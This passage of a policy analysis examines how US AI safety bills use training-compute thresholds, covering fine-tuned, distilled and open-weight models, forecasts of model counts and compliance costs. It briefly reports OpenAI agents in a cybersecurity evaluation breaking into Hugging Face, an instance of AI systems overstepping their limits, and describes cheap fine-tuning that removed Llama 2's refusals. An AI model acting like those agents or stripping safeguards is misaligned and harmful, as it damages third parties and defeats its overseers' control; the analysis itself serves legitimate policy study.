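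Vague terms do less damage when they set a covered developer's duties than when they decide who is covered. A covered developer that is unsure whether a risk counts as catastrophic can ask its assessor or run another test. A company that is unsure whether it is covered may have no contact with the regulator, and may learn of its mistake only when it faces a penalty. H.R. 8094 reduces this problem by requiring the FTC to tell a company that it is covered at least 14 days before any enforcement action. Two weeks might be enough to publish a missing disclosure, but a bill that required a full safety evaluation would have to allow much longer and would need a rule for what happens to the model in the meantime.

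## How are fine-tuned, distilled and open-weight models treated?

A company can be unsure whether a law covers it even when the trigger is a simple count of training operations, because few models now come from a single training run. Developers often train small trial versions first and use an older model to write some of the training text. After the main run, they may apply *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and training favors the better attempts. Many developers start from a model that another company trained. A bill that uses an operation count must specify which of these steps to include.

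### What goes into the total

The answer can decide whether a model is covered. Suppose a developer's records for one model show the following:

| Step | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 8.0 × 10^25 | 8.0 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^25 |
| Writing training text with an older model | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^26 |
| Abandoned trial runs | 0.5 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 |

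The July text of the FRONTIER Act, as filed in the U.S. House of Representatives, has the most explicit rule of the federal bills for counting training compute. The total "includes" the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other substantial modification". That puts this model at 9.5 × 10^25, just under the threshold. The rule does not mention trial runs or the compute used to generate machine-written training text, which the EU counts. But "includes" does not normally mean "includes only", so a cautious developer would probably add the compute for machine-written text and treat the model as covered.

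Reinforcement learning raises a smaller counting problem. Suppose a model with N parameters writes 16 attempts at a problem, each T tokens long, and then trains on the four most useful. Writing takes about 2N operations per token and training about 6N:

Writing: 16 × 2NT = 32NT

Training: 4 × 6NT = 24NT

A rule that counted only the computing used to change a model's parameters would leave out more than half of this work. The FRONTIER Act counts "computing for" reinforcement learning, which seems to include the computing used to generate text.

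The bill is harder to apply to merged models. A developer can average the parameters of two models to make a third, which takes almost no computing. If each parent took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, the two together took 1.2 × 10^26. But the bill refers to "the original training run" and "a preceding foundation model", both in the singular, so it is unclear whether both parents count. Adding the parents' totals can also count the same training twice. If both parents were fine-tuned from one base model that took 5 × 10^25 operations, with 10^25 of fine-tuning each, the correct total is 7 × 10^25, because the base model's training happened only once.

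The bill's counting rule uses the phrase "substantial modification", which the bill defines elsewhere as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as a new feature or the release of its parameters, that calls for a new risk assessment. This is a drafting problem because such changes may involve no training. California's law has a nearly identical counting rule but refers to "material modifications". The House drafters probably changed the adjective because their bill already uses "material modification" for changes to a safety framework.

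### A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's model

Suppose an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. A start-up fine-tunes it on legal contracts with another 2 × 10^22 operations, which cost about $28,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Is the start-up now a frontier developer?

Under the FRONTIER Act, whether the start-up is covered depends on whose operations count. On a broad reading, all the operations in the model's history count, whoever performed them. The counting rule supports this reading because it adds the original run to later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", and only the later changes have to be the developer's own. The contract model's total is then slightly over 2 × 10^26, which makes it a frontier model trained by the start-up. On a narrow reading, the start-up is covered only if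 it used more than 10^26 operations itself.

The narrow reading seems better because the bill separately defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power that meets the technical specifications" for one. A frontier model must already be above the compute threshold, so the quoted words are redundant unless they refer to computing that the entity itself used, and courts generally avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant. The sponsor's description also supports this reading. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte says that the bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models".

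Still, Congress should not leave this to a judge. California's law is clearer because it requires that the person has used, or intends to use, that much computing, while the House bill has no such wording.

On the broad reading, the start-up would owe the transparency and incident reports of the bill's lowest tier. A hospital that fine-tuned a closed model through the developer's service might owe them too. The number of such modifiers could be very large. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face had more than 80,000 fine-tuned or otherwise modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024. The Llama models of that time were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so these modifiers would not have been covered, but a popular open model above that threshold could attract a similar number.

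The narrow reading also has a gap. One company could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and sell it to an unrelated company, which could train it with 9 × 10^25 more. The total would be nearly twice the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, but neither company would have reached the threshold itself.

Under S.2938, the U.S. Senate bill on Energy Department testing, a start-up that fine-tunes a model on contracts would be a developer if the fine-tuning "substantially modifies" the model, a term the bill does not define. The Department could then demand the system's training data, but the start-up would have only the contracts, and the original developer may never have published the rest.

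### How much modification should count?

A better rule would count the model's whole history but cover a modifier only if its own contribution was large. The European Commission took roughly this approach in guidelines it published in July 2025. A company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original was a model with systemic risk and the modifier cannot find out or estimate its training compute, the test is a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. The Commission calls the one-third figure indicative and expected few modifications to reach it at first.

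California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 set a fixed threshold for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model. A version with less fine-tuning would have been a "derivative", and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that its derivatives did not cause critical harm. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that the fine-tuning threshold applied only if the starting model was already covered. A developer that started from a model trained with 10^25 operations could apparently have kept training it without the additional computing ever counting toward coverage.

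Their own proposal is to count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. They derive the figure from a published scaling law, in which a model's prediction error falls as compute rises. Error varies by about 1 percent between otherwise similar runs, so they look for an improvement of 2 percent, which is large enough to be confident that it is real. The compute needed is

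0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4 percent more than the original, which they round up to 15.

Ignoring fine-tuning that uses up to 15 percent of the original training compute makes very little difference to which of a developer's own models are covered. It matters only if the original run used more than 8.7 × 10^25 operations, since a smaller model would need more than 15 percent to reach the threshold. The percentage is more useful for deciding when responsibility passes to someone who modifies the model. The table shows how much fine-tuning a modifier of the 2 × 10^26 model would have to do under each rule before being covered.

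| Rule | Modifier's own operations | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, broad reading | Any amount | Any amount |
| Senate Bill 1047 | 3 × 10^25 | $42 million |
| 15 percent of the original | More than 3 × 10^25 | $42 million |
| EU guideline, one-third of the original | More than 6.7 × 10^25 | $93 million |
| FRONTIER Act, narrow reading | More than 10^26 | $139 million |

None of the last four would cover the start-up, or somebody who spent $28,000 fine-tuning the same model on virology papers. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge an exception of this kind, citing a training method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute. A share of compute can identify a company that retrains a model and calls it fine-tuning, but it is a poor guide to whether a small change has made the model dangerous. A law would have to base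 that judgment on the kind of change, such as whether the modifier had removed safeguards or added data on pathogens.

### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher might answer millions of questions, and the student learns to predict those answers. If the student's developer has the teacher's parameters, it can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information than the chosen token alone. A company that can only use the teacher through a chat service has to train the student mostly on the text of the teacher's answers.

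The student can be far below the compute line even when the teacher is above it. Take a teacher that uses one trillion parameters per token and took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. Its student has 30 billion parameters. The student first trains on 15 trillion ordinary tokens and then on one trillion tokens that the teacher wrote:

Ordinary training: 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^24

Training on the teacher's text: 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1 × 10^12) = 1.8 × 10^23

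Writing the text: 2 × (1 × 10^12) × (1 × 10^12) = 2.0 × 10^24

The total is about 4.9 × 10^24 operations, or 5 percent of the threshold, even including the compute the teacher used to generate the student's training text. Adding the compute used to train the teacher would put the total over the threshold, but the FRONTIER Act's rule does not seem to count it. The rule covers changes to a preceding model, and this student is a separate model with its own parameters.

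How much ability passes from teacher to student is less certain. Pistillo and Villalobos collect examples in which distillation cut the compute needed by anywhere from 60 percent to a factor of 50, and they use "up to" ten times as a working figure. Most of their examples are small models from 2023 or earlier, and they say the experiments were not designed to measure compute savings. A student one-tenth the size of its teacher may also be less capable. The tenfold figure is better treated as a sign that the savings are large than as a conversion rate to write into law.

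They propose two remedies. One is to cover every student model whose teacher exceeds the compute threshold. This would cover the student in the example, but also a spam filter trained on labels written by a frontier model. The other is to divide the threshold by the expected saving from distillation, which would lower it to 10^25 operations for distilled models. This would exclude the spam filter, but also the student in the example, which used about half that much compute.

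The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in June 2025, included a version of the first remedy with a minimum cost. A separate clause covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million, a threshold that excludes spam filters. The student model above would cost about $4 million to train, or $7 million including the text generated by the teacher model, so the clause might not cover even this fairly ambitious student, depending on which costs counted.

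The clause probably mattered less than it appeared to, because the act's $100 million spending test would have excluded a small company that distilled a rival's model. The clause would mainly have affected large laboratories that sold small versions of their own models. Later amendments replaced the cost tests and did not keep the clause in this form.

A large laboratory could use distillation to keep its best model out of view. Pistillo and Villalobos describe an "incognito" teacher, a model that a company trains above the threshold but never releases, selling only the student distilled from it. Under the FRONTIER Act, training the teacher would still make the company a frontier developer. But the Act requires the company's safety framework to apply only to its frontier models, and the student isn't one, so the framework wouldn't have to cover the model that customers use.

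Any distillation clause also depends on knowing which model was the teacher. A company that copies a rival's answers without permission has an incentive not to report it, and may not know how much compute the rival used. Much of the web now contains text written by chatbots, so a developer can train on a frontier model's output unintentionally. A workable clause would probably have to cover only deliberate, large-scale use of another model's outputs.

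### Expansion and longer answers

Pistillo and Villalobos find that two other techniques create similar gaps. In *model expansion*, a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training, which they estimate takes 20 to 76 percent less compute than training a model of the larger size from scratch. The FRONTIER Act's counting rule would partly address this, because it would presumably include the smaller model's training compute in the total, but it does not adjust for the compute saved. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the American threshold to 5 × 10^25 operations for expanded models, or to 2 × 10^25 to be cautious.

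The other technique is to let a model compute for longer on each answer. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computing per answer can replace about 100 times more training, and they would add the excess to the training total. This is the least practical of their proposals. The length of an answer often depends on the user's settings and the question, so the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. If the developer has published the parameters, it will not know how long anyone runs the model.

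### Does publishing the parameters change anything?

None of the main federal testing bills exempts open-weight models in its coverage definition. Publishing a model's parameters counts as deployment under S.2938 and would have under S.5616. H.R. 8094's download trigger seems designed for open models.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of deployment includes making a model available for "modification, copying, or combination with other software", which describes an open release well. The definition excludes access given to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A laboratory might try to claim this exception by calling a public download a research release, but it would be hard to argue that millions of people had downloaded the model mainly to evaluate it.

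A company that already sells access to a model can face the bill's duties again if it publishes the model's parameters. The bill lists such a release as an example of a substantial modification, provided that the release warrants a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria for substantial modifications.

Some of the bill's other provisions accommodate open models. A large developer's framework must explain how the developer secures "nonpublic model weights", so it need not guard weights that it has deliberately published. But the bill also counts "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident without defining the term, and a company that publishes a model loses control of every downloaded copy. The drafters surely did not mean to count each open release as an incident, and a short definition would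 clarify this.

### The case for an exemption

Outside researchers can study an open model's internal workings and test it without the developer's permission. A business can run one on its own machines, which keeps its data private and prevents a supplier from raising the price or withdrawing the model. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organizations signed a letter that made similar arguments and asked for targeted measures instead of sweeping restrictions. Some signers have a commercial interest, including Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run open models.

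Slater (2026) writes in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that proposals often assume one company develops a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens afterward. That assumption fails for open models because the developer cannot watch for misuse, cut off a user or install a correction on somebody else's computer. Slater reports that open-source developers in California pointed out such mismatches to lawmakers and won changes that kept the safety goals.

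The White House plan for its own voluntary reviews goes further and would exempt lower-cost open models, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in August in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* calls for a legal safe harbor for open weights, arguing that Chinese laboratories have become the world's default source of them.

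### The case against

A developer that sells access to a model can withdraw that access if something goes wrong, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once its weights are published. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act issued a week after publication could at most stop further downloads from cooperative sites.

Users can also remove an open model's safeguards cheaply. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish fine-tuned several of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, so that the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. They used one graphics processor and spent less than $200. Testing how well an open model refuses dangerous requests therefore shows little about its risk. The evaluator has to remove the safeguards first, then test what the model can do.

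Supporters of open release reply that a new model adds little danger if a similar one is already available. That argument is sensible where it is true, but the FRONTIER Act treats it inconsistently. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons that "is not publicly available", and an open model that already gives the same help would seem to make it publicly available. Yet the exception for public information applies only if the source is something "other than a foundation model", so a developer could cite a textbook but perhaps not a rival's open model.

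A published model is hard to control, which is a good reason to exempt its developer from duties that depend on control, such as monitoring users. But this doesn't justify exempting an open model from testing before release, because a bad result after release comes too late to change anything. A full exemption would also reward a company for publishing a model that it expected to fail the tests. The EU's AI Act comes closer to the right approach. It exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

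### Would the SAFE AI Act draft end open release?

A law can end open release without banning it if it gives developers duties they cannot meet once a model is public. Mike Masnick made a similar charge against Anthropic in Techdirt in July 2026. Anthropic had not signed the industry letter and had never released an open-weight model. Masnick wrote that the company opposed a ban on open models while asking to prohibit what makes them useful. He was criticizing a company's position, months before the SAFE AI Act draft appeared, but the same worry applies to two of the draft's provisions.

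Under the liability rule for models' unintended actions, who pays for damage caused by a modified copy depends on who counts as its developer. Suppose a stranger downloads an open model, fine-tunes it and connects it to a company's network, where it damages another firm's systems. If the original developer has to pay, anyone who publishes a model accepts liability for every copy, though most copies bring in no income and none can be switched off remotely. Few companies would then publish a model above the threshold. If the stranger counts as the developer of the modified copy, open release remains possible, but a trivial amount of fine-tuning could release a wealthy company from liability and leave the victim to sue somebody with no money.

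The other is the government's power to require human oversight. A company can maintain human oversight of models on its own servers, but it can only ask people who download a copy to do the same.

The objection has force, but it depends on how the draft assigns responsibility for copies. The sponsors' November announcement, from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, does not mention open-weight models, and in it Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text. They could borrow from Senate Bill 1047, which required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. It made the original developer responsible for lightly modified versions and the modifier responsible for heavily modified ones. The original developer might be liable for faults present at release, and the modifier for faults its changes introduced. Courts would find some of those cases hard to separate,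 but neither party would be liable for every fault.

### Whom could a law bind when the developer is in China?

Several bills are worded broadly enough to cover foreign developers. The FRONTIER Act covers an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", and S.5616 covered models accessible to users in the United States. A Chinese laboratory that publishes a model for Americans to download could meet either description, but collecting a fine from it could be difficult if it has no American office, customers or bank account.

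The alternatives are the American companies that host the model's file, may run it for customers in the cloud, or build products on it. The FRONTIER Act's duties fall on whoever trained the model, so on the narrow reading none of these companies would have duties under it. S.2938's definition of a developer also includes anyone who "owns" an advanced system for use in commerce, which might cover a cloud company with its own copy. H.R. 8094 applies to anyone who provides services from a covered model. But these companies did not see the training, so they could not hand over the training data or explain how the laboratory had tested for biological risks. A law that required this would in practice forbid them to offer the model.

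A narrower duty would cover only what cloud companies can do, such as testing the model as they offer it, reporting serious incidents among their customers and ceasing to serve it under an emergency order. It would not cover anyone who runs a copy on private machines, including the people most determined to misuse it. Part of the EU's approach is to require foreign providers of models with systemic risk to appoint a representative in Europe, which at least gives officials someone to contact. This works best for companies that want to keep selling there.

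These limits strengthen the competitive argument for sparing American open models, since burdensome requirements on them could push users toward foreign models that nobody had tested under American law. They are not evidence that the American models are safe. The government can also test a foreign laboratory's open model without the laboratory's cooperation. CAISI published an assessment of several DeepSeek models in September 2025, and it could run the open ones on its own computers because their parameters were available to download.

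## How many models and companies does the line catch, and do they pose the risk?

A law that covers a dozen large companies raises different problems from one that covers every software firm with a few million dollars to spend. Epoch AI keeps the most detailed public list of very large models. By mid-2025 it had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations, the European line, and it put only two of them above 10^26. Twelve developers were responsible for the 33:

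| Developer | Models at or above 10^25 | Estimated above 10^26 | No numerical estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Google | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 1 (Claude Opus 4) | 0 |
| xAI | 2 | 1 (Grok-3) | 0 |
| Inflection, Meta, Mistral, Zhipu | 2 each | 0 | 0 |
| Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei, NVIDIA | 1 each | 0 | 0 |

Five of the twelve are outside the United States: Mistral in France, the Saudi oil company Aramco, and ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu in China.

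A bill with a line at 10^25 would cover a different set of models from these 33. Epoch AI counts all fine-tuned versions of a model as one entry, and it lists another 22 models that are probably below 10^25 but might not be. Three of the 33 are video generators, which S.5616 would have left out. Many of the duties in the federal bills fall on developers, so the number of companies is a better guide than the number of models to how many firms would need auditors and lawyers.

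### Estimating compute that companies don't disclose

Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 entries as high-precision. For most of those nine, the developer had published the model's size and the amount of training data. Sometimes the main evidence is a comment about cost. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and from this Epoch AI infers that training took between 1.1 × 10^25 operations and 1.0 × 10^26, which equals the American line.

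For several other language models, Epoch AI works backward from test scores:

1. It collects benchmark scores for models whose training compute is known.
2. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve that relates compute to score.
3. It reads the undisclosed model's compute off each curve and takes the median.

Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute it already knew. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent range from 1.1 to 5. For example, Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek-V2 took 4.6 × 10^24 operations, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

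Errors of this size could change which side of the legal line a model falls on. If estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, estimated at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, might have used anywhere from about 2.1 × 10^25 to 1.9 × 10^26. That range runs from about a fifth of the 10^26 line to almost twice it. If the same margin applied to every figure that Epoch AI does not rate as high-precision, the number of listed models above the line could be anywhere from one to nine, not counting the eight models with no figure.

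This uncertainty makes it hard for members of Congress to know how many companies a bill would cover, and for officials to find a developer that should have reported but didn't.

### Forecasts to 2028

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, used Epoch AI's data to forecast how many released models would exceed each line by the end of 2028. Their method has four steps:

1. They project the world's total computing for AI. Training compute had grown 6.3-fold a year in the data, while a detailed analysis of chip supply and use gave 3.4-fold growth for all AI work. They give the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one, which produces a median of about 4.1-fold.
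2. They assign 40 percent of this computing to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.
3. They estimate the size of each year's largest training run from its share of all training compute. In most past years that share was between 10 and 50 percent.
4. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023, and count the models above each line.

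Several of these inputs are uncertain, so the method draws them at random from plausible ranges and reports the spread of results:

| Line | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The fourth step explains why the count accelerates. Historically, the models in each tenfold size range have together used roughly ten times as much compute as those in the range below, so each range contains about the same number of models. Kumar and Manning expect around 15 new models a year in the range just below the largest run. The law covers one such range of new models each year when the largest run is ten times the legal line, and two when it is a hundred times the line.

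The number of models above a lower level, 10^23 operations, has already grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* counts two in 2020 and more than 40 released in 2023 alone. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts at least 324 by May 2025.

That report also projects that about 30 notable models will cross the 10^26 line by the start of 2027 (10 in a conservative scenario, 80 in an aggressive one) and 235 by 2030. "Notable" models are those that are widely cited or used, expensive, state of the art or historically important, so both forecasts miss some less prominent ones.

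It is too early to judge Kumar and Manning's forecast for 2028. If the number of models above 10^26 grew at a constant percentage rate from 2 in April 2025 to their median of 81, it would reach about 11 in December 2026. That is close to Epoch AI's conservative scenario and well below Epoch's median.

The largest training runs may also have grown more slowly than Epoch AI assumed. In its median scenario, training compute grows 4.6-fold a year, which would have taken the largest run from Grok-3's 4.6 × 10^26 FLOPs in February 2025 to nearly 7 × 10^27 by November 2026. That month, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who formerly advised the Trump administration on AI, still put leading models at about 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. His figure is a round number, but he had no reason to understate it, because he was arguing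 that leading models already used far more compute than a proposed legal threshold.

Chip sales also fit the lower of Kumar and Manning's two growth rates much better than the higher one. For the lower rate, they assumed that the computing power available for AI would grow 2.25-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

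A count between 10 and 30 therefore seems more likely for December 2026 than one near 80. In mid-2025, developers on Epoch AI's list averaged almost three models each. At the same ratio, 10 to 30 models would come from roughly four to eleven companies.

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

The argument that compute lines cover too much became a political dispute in October 2026. On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The draft treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier systems. Sacks objected the next day. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Anthropic's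 AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*). In November he added that the line was about a hundredth of the compute used to train the leading models, and that rich laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small ones.

Whether he is right about start-ups depends largely on whether the draft has a developer-size test. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, described the draft as "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The ideas were those of the Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic (2026) had published in June. Under the framework, a developer has duties only if it meets both of these conditions:

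- It develops models that take more than 10^25 operations to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

A start-up with $50 million in revenue and $100 million in research spending would therefore have no duties, even if it trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. When the framework came out, The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that the combined test would cover only a few developers. The second condition requires high revenue or high research spending, so it also covers a laboratory that spends heavily and sells nothing. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would leave such a laboratory in its lowest tier.

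Cimino's description suggests that the draft kept the size test, but doesn't prove it, since he also said that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted. Sacks's objection is mostly wrong about small companies if the draft includes the test, but stronger if it doesn't.

Even then, "most of Silicon Valley" is hard to reconcile with the forecasts, at least for this decade, because Silicon Valley has thousands of start-ups. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts put 84 more models above 10^25 than above 10^26 at the end of 2028, compared with 28 more in April 2025, so lowering the line adds about 15 models a year. Epoch AI warns that the true number of models above a line far below the frontier could easily be four times its projection, which might raise the difference to 60 a year.

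But Sacks said "eventually", and his claim holds up better over a longer period. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million. In the chip-supply analysis that Kumar and Manning use, chips become 1.65 times more efficient each year. If rental prices per chip stayed the same, the run would cost about $1.1 million after five years, which many ordinary software companies could afford. The cost of a 10^26 run would fall to $14 million in about four and a half years, so a line at that level would only delay the problem. His argument therefore counts against any compute line that has no size test and that nobody can raise.

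The law could also cover start-ups much sooner if it counted the original developer's operations toward a fine-tuned model, because Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is already over Anthropic's line.

With a size test, a fixed line would gradually take in only large companies. Suppose a maker of accounting software earns $600 million a year from AI features and, in 2031, spends $1 million training a model to read invoices. It would meet both conditions and owe the same reports as a leading laboratory. The rule would be over-inclusive in that case, though a company of that size could pay for the paperwork. There might well be a dispute over which of its revenue counts as "AI-derived", because almost every product it sells would contain some AI.

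Sacks and Anthropic also disagree about what the line is for. Sacks's post asked whether 10^25 operations was still the frontier, which assumes that the line should rise as the leading developers use more compute. Anthropic's framework bases its scope on the company's "current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models". If a developer could build a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, the line should stay there even if the leaders use far more. The framework doesn't show that this is the right amount. GPT-4, which was trained with about twice that much compute, has been public since March 2023 and has not caused a catastrophe of the kind the bills describe, although a developer could build a much better model today with the same compute.

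Safety advocates attacked the draft as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. Cimino's reply promised clearer language on state laws and defended the draft's "risk thresholds", by which he meant the amount of harm that counts as catastrophic, not the amount of compute.

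The draft's broad coverage is less burdensome because the draft is a weak safety law. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing, in one of a few listed ways, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A harmless model above the line would need an outside evaluation but would be in little danger of a ban.

### Does more compute mean more danger?

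Sara Hooker made the most detailed case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Her employer, Cohere, sells language models and so had a commercial interest in the rules. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly. Newer small models often beat older large ones, and better data, further training and extra computing during use can all improve a model while adding little to its training compute. She concluded that the thresholds governments had adopted were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk.

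Epoch AI's attempts to infer compute from test scores support much of this critique, though they were not meant to test it. The method works only among models of similar efficiency, so Epoch AI calibrated it on models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It did not apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro because a later model can reach a given score with less compute, so the estimate would have been too high. It also excluded reasoning models such as o1, which do extra computing while they answer. Hooker had warned about both problems in 2024, before OpenAI released o1.

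In the same exercise, scores on general tests were enough to estimate training compute to within a factor of 2.2 on average among models of the same generation. This is evidence against a stronger version of her argument, in which compute reveals almost nothing about capability. Compute remains a fair guide to which of this year's models are the most generally capable, but a poor one for comparing them with models from three years ago.

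A generally capable model is not necessarily dangerous, but some of the leading models clearly do pose the risks that the bills describe. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). Mowshowitz treats the incident as a real example of harms that legislators could previously only imagine. OpenAI has not published the training compute of the models involved, but a leading model of mid-2026 was very probably trained with more than 10^26 operations.

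More ordinary harms are harder to find. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that US adults were no more likely to face cyber incidents than when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, one of its leading models. This is mildly reassuring about everyday crime, but it provides little evidence about the rare, very large attacks that most of the testing bills are meant to prevent.

The evidence of risk is weaker for models further down Epoch AI's list. Inflection-2, from 2023, is there because its developer reported using 10^25 operations, but it is no longer considered a frontier system. Sora and Veo raise concerns about fake video, but they are unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. If Congress set a line at 10^25 and included older models, much of the first year's work would be confirming that such systems are harmless.

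### What does it cost to cover a harmless model?

Compute works as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler propose, only if covering a harmless model by mistake places little burden on the developer. Neither S.2938 nor Anthropic's framework releases a model that tests well from its requirements. The framework's duties depend on compute and company size, so whatever its tests find, a covered developer must publish a risk report every six months, hire an independent evaluator, certify its compliance each year and protect its systems against outside attackers and its own staff.

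There are few estimates of what this would cost. The Commerce Department's estimate for its 2024 reporting rule implies about 330 hours a year for each of 15 companies, or roughly $50,000 per company per year at an assumed $150 an hour. The Department had an interest in a low estimate because it was proposing the rule, but even ten times that amount would be a small expense for these companies. A full outside audit would cost far more. The table shows the cost of the reporting rule and of a hypothetical $5 million audit, each as a share of the computing cost of one training run at $2 per chip-hour.

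| Training run | Computing cost | Reporting at $50,000 | Audit at $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | $14 million | 0.4% | 36% |
| 10^26 operations | $139 million | 0.04% | 3.6% |
| 10^27 operations | $1.4 billion | 0.004% | 0.4% |

Sacks's point about fixed costs is sound for the audit in the top row, because an expense that is minor for a leading laboratory could keep a small company from training a model at all. It is not a good objection to a reporting duty at the same line. A size test would exempt small companies from the audit.

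Companies that already do the required work would pay less than these figures suggest. When Anthropic endorsed California's frontier AI law in 2025, it said the law would formalize practices that it and many other leading developers already followed. Anthropic has an interest in making the burden sound small, but Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had also adopted similar practices voluntarily.

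*When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* draws the opposite lesson from such practices, arguing that a law protects established companies when it makes the safety apparatus they already have a condition for deploying a model. On this view, exempting small laboratories does not solve the problem, because they would need the same apparatus as soon as they grew enough to compete. The concern is reasonable, but the cost is modest by that stage, since a $5 million audit would take 1 percent of AI revenue at a company that has just reached $500 million.

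Delay could do more damage than fees. In August 2026, Sacks wrote that mandatory testing would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and would handicap the United States against China. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) responds that San Francisco regulates its restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but AI companies could lose customers to Chinese rivals while waiting for approval, a risk restaurants don't face.

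If the number of models grows steadily toward Kumar and Manning's median forecast, about 50 new models would exceed 10^26 in 2028. If each took the full 90 days that S.5616 allows for a first review, about a dozen would be under review at any time. A line at 10^25 would add about four more. Reviewing a dozen frontier models at once would require a large expert staff, so a shortage of evaluators could cause long waits even with the line at 10^26.

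## Does a fixed compute line miss dangerous models as training becomes more efficient?

Researchers keep improving *algorithmic efficiency*, which means reducing the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance, through better network designs, cleaner data and better training settings. A compute line, however, stays where Congress sets it. A new model might therefore fall below the line even though it performs as well as an older model that exceeded it, and most of the federal bills would not require anyone to test the new one.

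### How fast the requirement falls

Suppose the compute needed for a fixed level of ability halves every h months. If that ability took C operations at the start, then after t months it takes

C × 2^(−t/h)

President Biden's executive order set the 10^26 line in October 2023, which is 38 months before December 2026. With a halving time of 8 months, the requirement for a model that took 10^26 operations in 2023 has become

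10^26 × 2^(−38/8) ≈ 3.7 × 10^24

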